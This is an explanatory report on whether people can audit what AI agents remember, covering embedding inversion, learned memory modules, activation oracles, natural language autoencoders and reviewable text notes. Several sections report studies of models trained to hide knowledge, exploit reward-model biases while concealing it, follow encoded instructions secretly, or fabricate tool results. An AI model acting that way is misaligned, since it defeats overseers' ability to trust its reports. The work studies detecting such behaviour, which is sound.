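*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, November 2026) provides the most useful figures for current memory systems. Elaasar and Lopes adapted vec2text to two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and included GTR-base, the older open model behind the 92% result, for comparison. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, each text 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a one-line note. The table shows how many texts the method recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

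| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These rates are lower than the 92% from 2023, but that doesn't mean embeddings have become safer. The two studies tested different texts. Elaasar and Lopes also allowed at most five rounds of correction and considered one candidate at a time, whereas Morris and colleagues used 50 rounds and compared several candidates in each. A more thorough attack might well recover more.

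However, part of the success may not come from the embeddings, because many health questions begin with stock phrases that a language model can guess, such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how often the method would succeed without the right embedding, and they trained each model only once. Their results are therefore better evidence that private text can leak than that any of the three embedding models is safer than the others.

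At a recovery rate of 47.4%, an attacker who stole the embeddings of 10,000 health questions like the ones in the test would recover about 4,700 of them word for word. Many of the remaining reconstructions would still reveal what the person had asked about. Companies therefore have good reason to protect embeddings as carefully as the original texts.

An auditor checking what an agent has retained needs much more than this, because a note that the method fails to recover may be the important one. With general instructions, it failed to recover about three quarters of the texts exactly. Near misses are risky to rely on. In one of the clinical notes, vec2text turned the name "Rhona Arntson" into "Rhona Arpson". A similar error in the staging note could turn "without asking" into "without backing up", which would change the rule.

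An auditor with the same embedding model can check a reconstructed note by computing its embedding. If this exactly matches the stored embedding, the text is almost certainly the original, because different texts very rarely have the same embedding. A near match is not enough. In one setting that Morris and colleagues tested, the reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.99 to the original embeddings, but only 41% of them were exactly right. When a reconstruction fails the check, the auditor still doesn't know the original text.

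Measures that protect a store from thieves also make it harder to audit this way. Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the embeddings cut reconstruction quality to 13% of its previous level but made search results only about 2% worse. Seputis and colleagues found that storing the numbers less precisely also hindered reconstruction and kept the search useful.

When the store contains the text, an engineer doesn't need inversion but can still use the embeddings to find a common mistake. If someone corrects a sentence in the database without recomputing its embedding, searches will still find the new sentence by its old meaning. The engineer can detect this by computing a fresh embedding for each stored text and comparing it with the stored one.

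Another approach is to train a language model to answer questions about embeddings, as Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) did in *ctELM* for summaries of clinical trials. They added a small network that converts an embedding into a form that a language model can take as part of its prompt, and trained the combination on about 190,000 trial summaries. Given only an embedding, the model can write out the trial's summary or explain it in plain language. It can also compare two embeddings and list what the trials have in common and how they differ. For an agent's memory, such a model might one day explain how two notes with nearly the same score differ. But Ondov and colleagues regard these models as specific to the texts and tasks they were trained on, so a company would have to train one on notes like its agent's.

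One of their experiments also shows why an auditor should be careful with such descriptions. They averaged the embeddings of two randomly chosen trials, which gave a vector that belonged to no real trial, and had the model write a summary for it. Two medical experts from the research team then saw each invented summary next to a real one and had to pick out the real one. They chose wrongly 44% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The model could presumably write a similarly convincing description of a note that nobody ever wrote.

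## Can anyone read memory held in learned modules or weights?

A vector store usually keeps readable text beside its numbers. Parametric and latent memory often don't, but developers have good reasons to build them. Doubling the length of a text in a context window roughly quadruples the work of comparing its tokens. A learned module has a fixed size, so reading it takes the same amount of computation however much text it has absorbed. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) reported in *Titans* that their design could work with more than two million tokens and found facts hidden in long texts more accurately than the models they compared it with.

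Some knowledge is also hard to put into words, unlike the staging permission, which a sentence can state in full. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, argues that agents working from images lose the layout of a screen, the details of its buttons and the continuity of movement when they convert what they see into text. The same is probably true of skills. After hundreds of attempts, an agent may have learned to get through a badly designed booking site, but a note saying "be patient with the date picker" would record little of what it learned.

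### Five designs

Titans contains a small network, M, that keeps learning while the model runs. From each token the system computes a key k and a value v, both lists of numbers, and M has to learn to return the value when it receives the key. Its error is the squared distance between what it returns and what it should return:

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

After each token, the system changes M's weights to reduce this error:

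Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the system moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount that θ controls. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise" because it is large when a token differs from what M has learned so far. The η term, called momentum, carries over part of the previous change, so M also records what comes just after a surprising token. The α term makes M forget by shrinking all the weights. An α of 0 keeps the whole memory, and an α of 1 erases it. The model sets θ, η and α anew for each token, using rules it learned in training. To read from M, the system passes a query through it without changing the weights.

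Whether M retains a developer's remark about staging depends on a gradient and three coefficients, not on a decision anyone makes in words. What it retains lasts beyond the session only if someone saves the weights.

Behrouz and colleagues tested only models with 170 million to 760 million parameters, very small by current standards. They released no code, and *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the results hard to reproduce, partly because the original description left several design choices open. Google Research's *Titans + MIRAS* presents a theoretical framework for designing more memories of this kind. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes one successor, Hope, which combines a version of Titans that generates its own keys with a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. *Decision Titan* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning from recorded data.

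*MEMORYLLM* (2024) describes a form of latent memory, a pool of vectors in every layer of the model. To store a new text, the model processes it together with the latest vectors in the pool and produces K new ones. It then drops K old vectors at random to make room. If the pool held 2,560 vectors per layer and each write replaced 256, each vector would have a 90% chance of surviving a write. Ten writes after a text was stored, about 35% of its vectors would remain, and nobody could tell which part of the text had been lost.

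*M+* (2025) extends this design by moving displaced vectors to a long-term store, from which the model can retrieve them. In *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026), each write comes with a plain-language instruction about what to learn from the document. The instruction is a readable record of what somebody wanted the model to retain, but the model may have retained something else.

A Cartridge stores a collection of documents as a trained key-value cache. An ordinary key-value cache holds the vectors that a model computes for each token in its prompt, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. According to *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), a Cartridge is 10 to 100 times shorter than the ordinary cache for the same text. To make one, the model first writes questions and answers about the documents. Training then adjusts the cache, but not the model's weights, until the model responds as it would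 with the documents in its prompt.

A Cartridge is smaller than the ordinary cache but much larger than the documents themselves. With 32 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, a Cartridge that shrinks 100,000 tokens to 1,000 positions contains about 66 million numbers. *Cartridges* (2025) reports that users can join several Cartridges and query them together without further training, and names long-term memory for chatbots as a hoped-for use. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025), an early look inside them, suggests that the keys act as routers that different Cartridges can share. This finding concerns how the model finds information in a Cartridge more than what the information is.

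An adapter is a small trained add-on to a frozen model. The usual kind, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices, BA, to a large weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 LoRA adapter uses about 66,000 numbers, whereas changing the matrix directly would take nearly 17 million. The adapter's individual numbers have no fixed meaning, because doubling every number in B and halving every number in A gives exactly the same update. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by converting each adapter to a standard form, then trains a network on the converted adapters to classify them by their attributes and predict how well they perform. This still falls far short of listing what an adapter has learned.

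Sparse memory layers spread information over a very large table. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes tables with 1 million to 100 million keys, of which each token activates at most about 0.03%. Each key combines two half-keys, so the model can search a million keys by checking two lists of 1,000 half-keys. When the system learns something new, it changes only the entries that the new text uses heavily and ordinary training text rarely uses. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to existing models and found that the models learned facts quickly with little forgetting. Training all the weights instead taught the models less and badly damaged their performance on mathematical word problems.

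These designs differ in how much an engineer can establish without making sense of the numbers.

| Design | What an engineer can establish from ordinary records | Use at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Titans and successors | How much the module changed at each step | Research |
| MemoryLLM and successors | With a long-term store, which document each group of vectors came from | Research |
| Cartridges | Which documents went in, and how the model responds without them | Research |
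| Adapters | Which data trained the adapter, and how the model responds without it | Common for specialising models; research as memory that an agent updates itself |
| Sparse memory layers | Which slots changed, and when | Research |

The memory features in widely used products are different. In *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, Hornstein gives two examples, ChatGPT remembering details about its users and Claude Code taking notes automatically. He also reports that a start-up called First Person Labs wants models to become more personal than this.

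### Two items in one set of weights

The simplest learned memory adds each new item to the same weights. Suppose one has two weights and stores whether the agent may wipe a database without asking, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The staging database has the key (1, 0) and the value 1. The customer's trial database has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value −1. The keys are fairly similar because both databases are outside production.

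To store the items, the system multiplies each key by its value and adds the results:

1 × (1, 0) + (−1) × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8)

To look up an item, it multiplies the weights by the key, number by number, and adds:

- Staging: 0.4 × 1 + (−0.8) × 0 = 0.4
- Customer's trial: 0.4 × 0.6 + (−0.8) × 0.8 = −0.4

A person who opens this memory sees only the weights (0.4, −0.8), not the two items stored in it. No tool could recover the original list from the weights alone, because other contents would have produced the same weights, such as the key (1, 0) with the value 0.4 and the key (0, 1) with the value −0.8. Someone who already has the keys can look up the answers, but they are distorted. Because the similarity of the keys is 0.6, each item shifts the other's answer by 0.6 towards its own value, so a firm yes and a firm no both become weak.

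Behrouz and colleagues describe how this kind of memory overflows as a text gets longer. The Titans update is better because it corrects an error instead of just adding. With the same two items, no momentum or forgetting, and θ = 0.5, each write corrects the whole error for these keys. The first write gives the weights (1, 0). Before the second write, the customer's key returns 0.6 when it should return −1, so the system subtracts 1.6 times that key, which gives (0.04, −1.28). The customer's key now returns exactly −1. But although nobody mentioned staging, the staging key now returns 0.04, so the newer item has almost erased the older one.

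Repeating both writes many times would bring the weights to (1, −2), which returns both values correctly. Training can therefore remove the distortion if the memory has enough capacity, but it doesn't make the memory legible, since (1, −2) is no easier to read than (0.4, −0.8). In a real module, with millions of weights and several layers, someone who managed to locate an item would still have to remove it without disturbing the others.

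### Asking the model, and probing it

An auditor who can't read the weights can still ask the model what it has learned. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested this with models they had trained on biographies of 100 invented people, each with a favourite food, sport, board game and so on. The models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes/no versions. An auditor who asks an agent "May you wipe the staging database without asking?" could therefore get an unreliable answer, even if the agent would reveal what it believes when asked to describe that database.

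Models can also hide what they have learned. Karvonen and colleagues worked with models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets, including some that consistently treated the user as a man or as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Having the models complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is" was the most successful way to get around such denials without looking inside the models.

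Another option is to train a model to describe its own changes. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) does this by training an adapter on many altered copies of one model, each paired with a question, such as what topic the copy was trained on, and the known answer. With the adapter attached, a newly altered copy should be able to answer the same kind of question, as long as its changes resemble those in the training data. An agent's memory may not resemble them much, because it picks up hundreds of unrelated facts over months.

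Probes don't depend on the model's descriptions of itself. A probe is a small classifier, often a single weighted sum, that looks for one property in a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce while it processes a text. Researchers train it on examples with known answers. In an earlier study that Karvonen and colleagues cite, which used a similar set of invented biographies, probes identified the right attribute only 25% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues couldn't train probes on their own biographies, because many attributes occurred only three to five times. The staging permission would be harder still to probe for, because it is a single belief in a single agent. An engineer would first have to build copies of the model with and without it, which would require already suspecting that the model held it.

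### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples to answer questions about hidden instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after a passage, all from activations alone.

Activations show only what the model is using to process the current text, not everything it has stored, so an oracle can find a stored belief only if that text brings it up. In the test with invented people, the models read a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name a fact about that person, such as their favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. This test is the closest to reading an agent's memory, and the oracles often gave wrong answers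 about facts that the open models would have stated if asked directly.

They were more useful against models that conceal things. Some of these models gave hints about a word they never said. The oracle found the word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier method that looked inside the model found it 4% of the time. With models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.

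Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations on the same harmless prompt before and after further training. The oracle could often identify the subject of that training, such as risky financial advice. An engineer could make the same comparison with an agent's module at the start and end of a week. This might show that the agent had learned something about databases, but it probably wouldn't show what the rule was.

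The oracles were not trained to express doubt, so they tend to answer even when they are guessing. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by asking the same question ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight responses agreed. On a secret-word test, accuracy was 46.6% without this filter and 94.3% among the answers that passed it, but only 19.4% of cases passed. Out of 1,000 cases, an auditor would get about 183 right answers, 11 wrong ones, and no answer for the other 806.

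Bauer and colleagues also trained the oracle on better data and gave it activations from several layers at once. Its score on their test for invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6% (higher is better). They report that the oracles still hallucinate frequently. Extra training for narrow tasks didn't make them better than simple linear probes. When an auditor knows exactly what to look for and has labelled examples, a probe is the better choice.

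### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle can use the question to guess the answer, but Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) work without a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, writes a short explanation of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation between activations.

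The reasoning is that if the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from an explanation, the explanation must contain information about that activation. But the training doesn't require each sentence to be true. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA's explanation included a false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. The wrong title still indicated Korean history, so it may have helped the reconstructor rebuild the activation.

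The strongest evidence that NLAs can reveal information held in weights comes from a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate this model, and those with an NLA could find the cause of its behavior without seeing its training data. The explanations sometimes named the Oxford study.

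Two details make this result less reassuring for an auditor of agent memory. The NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its verbalizer had also learned about the study and might have supplied some of the information. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on a later layer of the same model, its explanations mentioned individual biases but not the reward models behind them, so an auditor who picked that layer would have missed the cause.

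Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs made false claims about the input text at a "substantial rate", which stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that were repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each explanation into separate claims and checked them against the text. It also tried to answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, from the explanation alone.

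| Model that the NLA describes | Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support | Questions answered correctly from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% |

Readers can therefore learn a good deal from explanations in which at least three quarters of the claims lack support. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs with the same method, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Anthropic had found that the rate stayed flat. The increase was slower with a different training signal, which rewards explanations that help remove noise from the activation.

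These percentages measure agreement with the input text, so they are not error rates for reading memory. If an NLA correctly reported that the model regarded staging as disposable, this check would count the claim as unsupported, because a belief that comes from the weights isn't in the input text. The error rate for stored beliefs might be lower or higher, and measuring it would require models with known contents.

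*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether explanations can separate a true account of an activation from a false one. The explanations identified the true account in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives described other conversations. But they did so only 56% to 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing, when the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four false claims. With the staging note, an NLA might show that the model was processing something about wiping a test database, but give little help in deciding between "without asking" and "only after asking".

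*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes tests that are closer to an auditor's work. In one, the model Qwen3-8B had to infer a writer's age or native language, or the period of a book. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, it answered more accurately from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text. The activations evidently contained information that the model couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better from the text alone, so this advantage may shrink as models improve.

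In another test, a broken tool made the task impossible, and Bazzani and Mossing selected cases in which the model invented a result without admitting it. Explanations of the invented passages often contained phrases such as "mock license records", and the test wrongly flagged only about 1% of honest transcripts.

The results were less encouraging on whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is much like asking whether the staging belief caused the wipe. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, an engineer has to remove the module and run the request again to find out whether it caused the action.

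Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding accurate statements about the text during a short final phase of training. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims mainly because they became vague.

NLAs are also slow. They generate about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, a length a coding agent can exceed in one session. Averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens reduces the computation. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, moderate averaging made fabrications easier to detect but secret words harder to find, because the secret showed up mainly at a single position.

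An engineer who suspects that a module holds the staging permission could run an NLA on the words of the June request and look for a recurring theme, such as disposable test data. Finding one would be a good reason to test the agent on a copy of the database. The absence of such a theme would be much weaker evidence, because the belief may show up in another layer, or only when a request mentions wiping.

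## Can people review a text memory as it grows?

Anyone with access to a text memory can open the files and read them without a probe or autoencoder, and developers often give this as a reason for using text. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which describes an agent with a folder of Markdown notes, argues that such memory will remain valuable because people can inspect and edit it. This is clearly true of the four-line staging file, but less obvious for an agent that has been taking notes for a year.

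### How long it takes to read everything

*RSIAgent* (2026) reports the sizes of some real memories, written by agents that complete practice projects and note what they learn. One agent kept the same twelve files while their total size grew from about 110 to 317 kilobytes, as it added to its editing manuals, checking procedures and records of failures. English text takes roughly six bytes per word, including the space, and an adult reads about 250 words a minute. For the larger size, that gives:

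317,000 bytes ÷ 6 ≈ 53,000 words

53,000 words ÷ 250 ≈ 212 minutes, or about three and a half hours

At 110 kilobytes, the same memory would have taken about an hour and a quarter to read. These figures are for reading straight through without checking anything, and technical notes take longer to read than ordinary prose. If a company had 50 such agents, one person would need about 177 hours, more than four working weeks, to read each memory once.

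Reading only the changes is quicker, and a git history like the one in MemFS makes them easy to find. But agents also rewrite old notes. In one round of tidying in *RSIAgent*, the agent created two files, modified nine others and increased its memory from 40,186 to 55,506 bytes. The net growth takes only about ten minutes to read, but a reviewer would also have to compare the old and new versions of nine files. Another round reduced a memory from 13,243 to 11,510 bytes, and a reviewer would want to know what the agent had removed. The reduced memory takes less than eight minutes to read, so complete review is practical for an agent with few notes.

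### Whether order survives growth

If an agent's notes are well organized, a manager who wants to know what the agent thinks it may do might need to read only one file on permissions rather than 53,000 words. *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents can keep their notes organized as the notes accumulate, and whether this helps the agents.

The study divides the work into three roles. A management agent files incoming material and reorganizes the folders. A search agent answers questions from the folders and cites its sources. An execution agent carries out tasks, and the system turns records of its work into skills, which are reusable instructions stored in the same folders. The researchers varied the strength of the management and search models, the amount of material, and the tools, which ranged from a full shell to a few file commands. They also compared agent-organized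 folders with a word-for-word copy of the material and with a system that retrieves short chunks of it. The tests used long conversations and tasks in simulated physical environments.

Organized folders roughly halved the work of retrieval when there was a lot of material, but they didn't produce better answers, and no form of storage gave the best answers in every setting. As the memory grew, it stayed organized only when the strongest model managed it. A company that gives the tidying to a cheap model may therefore get a folder that becomes harder to review every month. Changing the tools altered the memory's structure as much as changing the model did, so a better model isn't the only remedy. Accumulated notes still helped every model in the study, and early notes remained useful.

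Another study did find that organizing memory improved answers slightly. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) built SoMem, a system in which an agent groups information into topic documents and links each statement to the original messages. It answered 88.96% of questions correctly on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. Accuracy fell to 86.04% when they hid the topic documents and left only the original messages. It fell about three times as far, to 80.32%, when they hid the original messages instead. This result only weakly contradicts the filesystem study, because Fu and colleagues hid parts of one finished memory rather than comparing different ways of organizing the same material.

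Both studies measured how well models find things. A person can't run dozens of searches in a minute and probably depends more on sensible folders and titles, so a disorganized memory that only makes an agent run some extra searches could be impractical for a person to review.

### What the notes leave out

Someone who reads every note still can't see what the agent failed to write down. The agent's answers don't reliably show this either, because a wrong answer can come from a failure to write a note, find it or use it. *MEMAUDIT* (Bhargava and Barrento, 2026) separates these causes by scoring the written memory before any retrieval.

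For each test they fix the conversations, a set of possible notes with their lengths, the pieces of information that later questions will require, and a limit B on total length. The value of a set of notes X is:

F(X) = Σᵣ wᵣ min(1, Σᵤ aᵤᵣ)

wᵣ is the importance of a piece of information r, and aᵤᵣ is how fully note u covers it. Because of the minimum, a second copy of the same information adds no credit. The score is F(X) divided by the highest value that any permitted set of notes could reach within the limit. A program calculates this highest value exactly.

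Suppose later questions will require two equally important facts: a customer is using staging, and the old permission to wipe it has ended. The agent can store the June conversation in one of three forms.

| Possible note | Length | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "A customer is using staging" | 5 words | 1 |
| "The permission to wipe staging has ended" | 7 words | 1 |
| "A customer is using staging, so the permission to wipe it has ended" | 13 words | 2 |

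With a limit of 15 words, the best possible value is 2, so an agent that writes the five-word note scores 0.5. With a limit of 10 words, the long note doesn't fit and the same choice scores 1.

Bhargava and Barrento call a note that only cancels an older one a tombstone. When they removed both tombstones and combined updates, like the 13-word note, from the options in their artificial tests, even the best possible memory reached only 52% to 82% of the full value, depending on the limit. An agent that records new facts but not which old ones they replace is therefore likely to leave its readers, human or not, with incomplete information.

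They also scored notes that three existing systems had written on 87 short sets of real test conversations, using a simple importance rule to trim each system's output to about 100 words. Letta scored 0.73 and Mem0 0.43. The best possible selection from Mem0's notes would have scored 0.89, so Mem0 had written down most of what mattered, along with much else. A-Mem scored 0 because none of its full notes fit within the word limit. Its shortest note in each test averaged 1,768 words, which takes about seven minutes to read.

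The scores aren't a fair ranking of the products, because none of the three was designed for a 100-word limit or used this trimming rule. They do give an idea of what a person would learn from a quick look. In the staging example, however, it matters that the method gives credit for a tombstone but deducts nothing for leaving the old note in place. A memory that contains both can get full marks, even though someone who opens only the file with the old permission will learn the wrong rule.

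### Notes that go further than their evidence

A note can also be clear and complete but wrong. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 notes that two memory systems had written about long conversations. They split each note into the claims that must all be true for the note to be true. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence of the move, the job, and the causal link. They used two separate model assessments to check whether the earlier conversation supported each claim, and a further one to settle disagreements. People who reviewed a sample agreed with the resulting labels 96% of the time.

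The conversations supported 313 of the notes and did not support 78, about a fifth of the total. The other nine remained undecided. In one unsupported note, a woman was actively building a sports academy and her friends supported the project. In the conversation, she only hoped to set one up, and her friends were described only as generally supportive. The note wrongly combined details from the conversation, and nothing in its wording would make a reader suspicious.

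By the same standard, the staging note was flawed from the start, because the agent had turned a remark about the database's contents into permission to wipe the database. An engineer reading the file in April would have seen a clear, plausible rule and needed the March conversation to discover that nobody had stated it.

Liu and Zhao tested whether a language model could catch such notes before the system stored them. Depending on the model and the method, it let through 59% to 90% of the unsupported notes. Errors were especially hard to detect when the evidence was spread over several conversations. In those cases, Qwen3-30B caught only 8.6% of the invalid notes when it made a general judgement of each whole note. Stricter checking made the checker reject valid notes too. When Gemma-4-31B had to confirm four additional details, all of them true, the share of valid notes it accepted fell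 from 93.3% to 2.6%.

Such errors matter because agents tend to treat their notes as correct. In a controlled test, Liu and Zhao gave a model either a correct note or a distorted version, then asked a question that depended on it. The distorted version raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points. Repeatedly summarising notes introduces further distortions.

### Notes that cite their sources

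A note that cites its source gives the reader something to check. GitHub uses such notes for Copilot, its family of coding agents. Each one contains a subject, a fact, references to the lines of code that support it, and a reason for remembering it. An invented example for the company in the staging story might be:

```
subject: "Staging database"
fact: "Staging has the same tables as production."
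citations: ["db/staging.sql:1", "db/production.sql:1"]
reason: "Developers must change both sets of tables together."
```

The agent's prompt tells it to open the cited lines before relying on the note. If the lines contradict the note or no longer exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the lines support the note, the agent can store it again with a new date. Because agents check a note when they need it, nobody has to review the whole collection in advance.

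To test this, GitHub planted false notes whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reports that agents found the contradictions and corrected the notes in every case, but it doesn't say how many cases there were. Such errors are also fairly easy to catch. A note that goes slightly beyond what the cited lines support, like the one about the sports academy, would be a harder test.

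In trials, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on Copilot's code reviews rose from 75% to 77% with memory. These trials compared memory with no memory, so they don't show how much the citations contributed.

Code is an unusually convenient source because you can always check the current version. Zep's *Markdown is not agent memory* points out that many business facts, such as the reason someone flagged a customer's account, have no such source. The code also wouldn't show that a customer had started a trial on staging. Citations for these facts have to point to a conversation or document, which shows what someone said at the time but not whether it is still true.

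SoMem's software rejects any edit whose references don't lead to an existing record, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't check whether the record supports the statement. Notes with sources can also go out of date. In the LongMemEval-S benchmark, SoMem correctly answered 78% of questions about facts that had changed, compared with 91% for Mem0, although SoMem did better overall.

Citations can also be incomplete. In Liu and Zhao's sample, the cited passages alone were not enough to support 187 of the 400 notes, but other parts of the conversation supplied the missing evidence for 112 of them. A reviewer who deleted every note with inadequate citations would have removed more good notes than bad ones.

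Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, applied the idea to lessons that agents draw from past tasks. They first examined 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A model compared the runs and attributed 52% of these failures to the agent following a note. Most often, the note itself was wrong. An agent is told only whether a task succeeded, so its notes rest on guesses about which of its many actions made the difference.

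Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary of why the task succeeded or failed and to the complete record of what the agent did. They prompt the agent to follow these links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed task. They tested the same lessons with and without links on eight sets of tasks, including household chores in a text game and customer service.

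| | Average score | Failures on tasks the agent usually solved without memory |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (when run again) |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to their sources | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The links made each task about 17% more expensive to run. In the text games, agents opened a source in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. In 43% of the runs where they opened one, they changed their plan because of what they found.

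Some of the improvement probably came from the prompt rather than the evidence. WikiTrace also did better than lessons alone in runs where the agent never opened a source, and in those runs the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Telling an agent that its notes may be wrong seems to make it more selective. Lee and colleagues didn't test human readers, but the links would let an engineer trace a doubtful lesson to the events behind it without searching every old session. Lee and colleagues point out that the links would not show that the lesson is correct.

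### What ChatGPT shows its users

Most people who use an AI system with memory see only what the product's settings page displays, not a folder of files. ChatGPT has had two kinds of memory page, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes both because some users can still switch between them.

| | Saved memories | Improved memory |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A list of separate items | A summary |
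| What it can leave out | Anything ChatGPT takes directly from past chats, if the user allows that | Less relevant details, unsuitable details, and some information from sources that ChatGPT doesn't list individually |
| When it changes | When the user asks, or when ChatGPT decides to save something | Continually, as ChatGPT works through past chats in the background |

The list dates from 2024. In 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on past chats as well, and in June 2026 OpenAI began introducing a system that relies mainly on them. OpenAI's *Dreaming* attributes the change to saved memories going out of date. "You're going to Singapore in July" stayed on the list after July, whereas the new system can change it to the past tense. Thurrott (2026) also quotes an explanation that saved memories could contradict one another and that the old system relied on users to manage updates.

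The new memory may well be more accurate, but users can read less of it. A person can go through a list and know what each item is, whereas ChatGPT may still remember a topic that is missing from a summary. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for more detail, but then the user is relying on the model's own account of what it remembers. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user objects because they used the list as a simple way to configure ChatGPT, which a summary that keeps changing does not offer.

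Tracing has become easier in one respect, however, because ChatGPT can now show sources beneath an answer, such as a past chat, file or email that contributed to it. These can reveal the influence of an old chat, which the saved list could not show. OpenAI warns that the sources may not include everything that shaped the response, so the absence of sources is weak evidence that no past chat, file or email influenced it.

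Even the saved list contained mostly items that users hadn't asked for. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined a sample of ChatGPT memories and found no direct user request for 96% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 95.36%, among 7,051 memory updates. The first study identified requests by their wording, so it may have missed some indirect ones. Still, most users would have had to open the list to find out what was on it.

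### Whether anyone reads the notes

Zep calls the advantage of human review "mostly theoretical" because agents write the notes and people seldom read them. It concludes that a memory has to stay correct without a human curator. Zep gives no figures for how often people read Markdown notes. It also sells a competing product, a database that records when each fact was true and where it came from. It does accept that Markdown is often the right choice for one agent with one user.

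User studies support part of the objection. *What should AI forget?* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that people often only partly understand what AI systems remember and how this affects the systems' behavior. One study it covers found that people rated a chatbot lower when it had a memory they couldn't see, and higher when it displayed its memory. People evidently care about seeing the memory, but the higher ratings don't show that they checked its contents.

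In interviews with AI companion users reported in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one participant wanted to mark memories as outdated or wrong, two others discussed inspecting, changing or deleting them, and another wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. The interviews don't show how often people would act on these wishes. OpenAI's experience may be better evidence of what people do. Users of saved memories could delete outdated items at any time, but the lists still went stale, which suggests that few people maintained them, at least in a consumer product where a wrong memory usually does little harm. Engineers responsible for an agent that can wipe databases have a stronger reason to review its memory, but neither Zep nor these studies measured how often they do.

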